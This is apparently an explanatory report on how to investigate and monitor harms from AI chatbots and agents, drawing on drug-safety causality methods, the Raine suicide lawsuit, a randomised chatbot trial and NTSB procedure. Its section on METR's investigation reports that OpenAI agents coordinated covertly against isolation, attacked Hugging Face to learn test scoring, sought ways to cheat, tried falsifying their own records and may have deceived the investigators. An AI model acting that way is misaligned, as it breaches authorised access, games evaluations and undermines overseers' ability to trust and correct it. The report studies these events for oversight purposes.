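The centre says the categories can't prove that a drug caused an event or measure how much it contributed, but can reduce disagreement between assessors. Some disagreement remains. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, three health professionals at a Brazilian hospital independently judged 90 reactions in 64 patients, but their agreement was only slight. AI investigators should also judge cases separately, and should publish their reasons as well as the category.

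### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him prepare for his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI blocks users who seek copyrighted material, and the family says the company chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

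OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Carrier Management (2025), it argues that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or people he trusted more than 100 times. He also told it that people had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing" and said the company was trying to blame everyone else, including Raine for breaking its terms of use.

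OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted the conversations selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The timing fits the family's account, since the death followed the conversations. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious alternative explanation, but they don't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, because bad answers may affect vulnerable people most. The 100 referrals show that ChatGPT often gave good advice, but they don't show that its other answers were harmless. OpenAI has admitted, in a statement quoted by Information Age, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This makes the family's account more plausible but doesn't show what happened in Raine's case.

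Because Raine died, an investigator cannot see whether stopping ChatGPT would have helped him, but could still check whether his condition had improved during earlier periods when he used it less.

Based on the published accounts, a causal link is at least possible. "Conditional" is the better category for now, because the court has yet to weigh the full transcripts. Together with medical records and interviews, they could strengthen or weaken the case. The court will also consider matters that the drug categories leave out, such as whether OpenAI designed the product carelessly or failed to warn users.

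A monitor can't wait for a verdict in the Raine case. In February 2026, the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took charge. In August, a year after the family sued, the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

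A monitor also can't establish a cause just by adding up cases. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that the centre judges groups of similar reports by criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, including how strong the link is, whether it appears in different places and whether more exposure brings more harm. The 12 lawsuits can't meet most of these criteria, because lawyers select their clients and nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm.

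The lawsuits can suggest what to test, though. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be joined said the cases involved the same version of ChatGPT. That version may have been more dangerous than others, or it may just have been the one most people were using. Comparing harm rates between versions would help show which explanation is right.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a system changes the rate of harm. Researchers assign people to versions at random, so the groups are similar on average, even in ways nobody measured.

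*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by seven researchers at MIT and four at OpenAI. It included 981 adults, with an average age of 40, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers paid each participant $100 and randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, each combining one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

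The next table shows the main results, adjusted for people's scores at the start. Positive numbers mean a worse outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) | Assigned at random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Personal topics instead of any topic | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes |
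| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 | No |

The first three rows show small differences between the groups. The last row is a slope, so its size can't be compared with theirs. The slope also doesn't show cause and effect, because participants chose how long to talk.

The first three rows are also flawed because they hold daily use constant, even though the mode affected use. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If that voice harms people by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes some of the harm from the comparison. Comparing the randomly assigned groups without adjusting for time would avoid this.

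Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. But every group used a chatbot, so the season or holidays could explain both changes. The trial therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people more or less lonely than not using it. Participants used it for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, so the trial reveals little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. It was also far too small to detect rare harms. If one user in 10,000 has a mental health crisis in a given month, a trial of 981 people will probably include none.

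A better trial would randomly assign limits on use, include a group without a chatbot and last longer. It would also avoid the main weakness of Meta's Project Mercury by measuring outcomes that depend less on participants' expectations, such as days off work. Researchers couldn't ethically assign people to a version of the chatbot they believed to be dangerous, but they could give a new safeguard to a random half of users first.

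Companies already assign versions at random in their A/B tests. A monitor could ask a company to include a few survey questions about harm in those tests and to record who got which version.

### Rollbacks and staggered releases

A natural experiment uses a change made for reasons other than research. OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 was like taking a whole population off a drug. If a harm rose with the update and fell after the rollback, the fall would be especially useful evidence that the update caused the harm, because a harm that was increasing for other reasons would probably have kept increasing.

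All users had the update for only about four days. Suppose that hospitals normally admit ten people a day with a certain kind of crisis and that the update raised this by 20%. They would have admitted 48 people in four days instead of 40, but chance alone would produce at least 48 about 12% of the time. Some crises also take weeks to develop. OpenAI went back to a version that its own chief executive had reportedly criticised as sycophantic, so comparing the two versions would understate the effect of flattery. Monitors will learn more from short episodes like this if they measure something common, such as how often the chatbot agrees with a delusional claim.

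Staggered releases can provide more data. Suppose a company releases a new version in one region in March and in another in June, and a monthly survey records how many users per 100,000 report a certain harm.

| | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First region (new version from March) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| Second region (old version until June) | 18 | 22 | +4 |

Harm rose in both regions, perhaps because of a news story. Subtracting the second region's rise from the first region's leaves eight cases per 100,000 as the estimated effect of the new version. This estimate assumes that harm would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both regions, which is questionable if, for example, schools in the first region were holding exams. The company can check the estimate with the second region's release, because harm there should also rise by about eight cases per 100,000 after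 June. The evidence would be stronger if the company released the version in many regions in random order.

### How the NTSB investigates an accident

Trials and natural experiments can show that a system causes harm without explaining what went wrong. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has a well-tested procedure for that:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Investigators go to the site and secure wreckage, recordings and maintenance records. They can subpoena what they need.
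2. **Bring in the companies.** The NTSB invites manufacturers, airlines and others with technical knowledge to take part as "parties". They may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them.
3. **Establish the facts.** NTSB staff lead groups of specialists from the parties. The board later publishes the factual records in a public file.
4. **Analyse the cause.** The parties can submit their own conclusions, but only NTSB staff write the analysis.
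5. **Vote.** In major cases, the board's members meet in public to decide the probable cause and the recommendations.
6. **Follow up.** The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days. The NTSB then classes each response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up.

The investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 shows why several of these steps matter. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 in flight because somebody at the factory had removed it and put it back without its bolts. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, so the audio of the accident was overwritten. Boeing could find no record of the panel's removal. In June 2024 the NTSB ended Boeing's access to information from the investigation because the company had discussed that information with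 journalists.

In 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Blaming only the missing bolts would have been accurate but less useful, because Boeing could have replaced them and changed nothing else. Someone investigating an AI failure should likewise look beyond the model's mistake. At Kenwood High School, that would mean asking why a principal could overlook the message cancelling a gun alert.

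The FAA, the aviation regulator, grounded similar aircraft the day after the accident. The NTSB, by contrast, relies on persuasion, and by August 2024 recipients had acted on about two-thirds of its recommendations.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

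| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | Federal law | OpenAI's agreement |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven agreed questions, covering dates that OpenAI chose |
| Evidence | The NTSB can subpoena it | OpenAI supplied it, including extra data on request |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Publication | The NTSB decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
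| Correcting the problem | Recommendations, with tracked responses | Outside the scope |

METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The first set contained only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. To check it, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Outside investigators should always make a check like this, so that they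 don't have to rely on the company's word that the data are complete.

The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators also found that some agents had tried falsifying their own records, but found only small trials of this.

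The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had no direct access to the company's systems. Their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's corrections would be effective. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's inquiry found evidence that its training may have contributed. METR didn't check that inquiry's claims, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose, which is the most important question for preventing a repeat.

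The investigators disclosed two further weaknesses. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and couldn't rule out deception. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

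METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report points out, which is reassuring, but the investigation is still better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms and called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". Such access would probably require a law, since few companies would volunteer for it.

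### From a finding to a fix

Like the administrator of a reporting scheme, a monitor should decide in advance what evidence will lead to which action. A set of rules might look like this:

| Evidence | What the monitor does | What it asks of the company |
|---|---|---|
| One credible death or serious injury with a possible link | Opens an investigation and alerts the relevant authority within a day | Preserve the logs and the exact version |
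| A signal that holds up after staff read the reports | Publishes a notice that states how uncertain the cause is | Answer publicly within 30 days |
| A dangerous failure that staff can reproduce, or good evidence of a higher rate of serious harm | Recommends a restriction to the regulator | Roll back the version, switch off the feature or limit who can use it |
| The company refuses, or its fix fails | Publishes this and sends the evidence to bodies with legal powers | Give its reasons |

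Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to provide a way to revise thresholds as technology changes. That is sensible, but a monitor should apply a new threshold only to future cases and explain why it made the change.

A company doesn't need conclusive evidence to restrict a feature. If there is a 30% chance that a feature causes ten serious injuries a week, each week of delay results in three injuries on average. Switching off a feature that helps people also does harm, so the monitor should estimate that harm too. Developers can often roll back hosted software within a day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from every computer that has a copy.

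The company should state in its reply whether it accepts each recommendation, what it will do and by when. The case should stay open until someone has checked the result, because an announced fix may not work. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that included alerts about teenagers in distress, but later tests with fictional teenagers often produced no alert.

A monitor that acts only after bad months can also wrongly conclude that a fix worked. Suppose a product averages four injuries a month and the monitor intervenes after a month with nine. The next month will probably be better even if the company does nothing. The monitor should compare the new figures with the long-run average of four, rerun its original tests and look for new problems that the fix may have caused.

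Most independent monitors can't force a company to act, so they need help from organizations that can. Bommasani and colleagues point out that existing regulators may already have the authority to deal with harms that a reporting system reveals. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed hacks by their agents.

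Published findings can also lead to lawsuits. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly over its claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face hack, and that Iowa makes a separate claim about its testing of agents. Publication gave the states evidence they might not have found themselves, but it also gave other companies a reason to admit less. US law partly addresses this problem for the NTSB by barring the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, while still letting victims use the underlying facts.

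### Judging the monitor

Monitors can fail, and one that finds nothing may be looking in the wrong place. All monitors should therefore publish figures on their own performance every year.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first harm to signal | The median number of days, counting from the earliest case that anyone later finds | Harms that are still hidden don't count |
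| Signals resolved | The share of signals at least a year old that ended in a confirmed fix or a published reason for taking no action | Staff may choose easy cases |
| False alarms | The share of completed investigations that found no problem | A very low figure may mean that the threshold is too high |
| Cost | Spending per confirmed harm | Trivial harms may be cheaper to find |
| Harms found first by someone else | The share of confirmed harms that journalists, courts, companies or others found before the monitor did | The figure looks good if nobody else is looking |

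Suppose a monitor with a yearly budget of $1.2 million completes 30 investigations, of which 12 confirm a harm and 18 are false alarms. Other people find eight more harms first, which is 40% of the 20 known harms. The monitor has spent $100,000 per harm it found. If a lower threshold for investigating would add 34 investigations at $10,000 each and reveal four more harms, finding each one would cost $85,000. That is cheap for an error that could kill patients but expensive for one that gives people the wrong opening hours.

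The last measure is the hardest to manipulate, and current reporting laws do badly on it. GovAI notes that several jurisdictions already required reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents involving AI agents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies the agents had breached and government evaluators.

Response speed is worth measuring from the first warning as well as the first harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May 2026, about two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Measuring only from the attack would hide the missed opportunity to prevent it.

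A monitor can also test itself before a real harm occurs. An outside reviewer could send it 20 invented reports of the same scribe error, each worded differently, without warning the staff who read them. The reviewer would record how long the staff took to notice the pattern, then remove the reports before anyone contacted the scribe's maker or published figures that included them.
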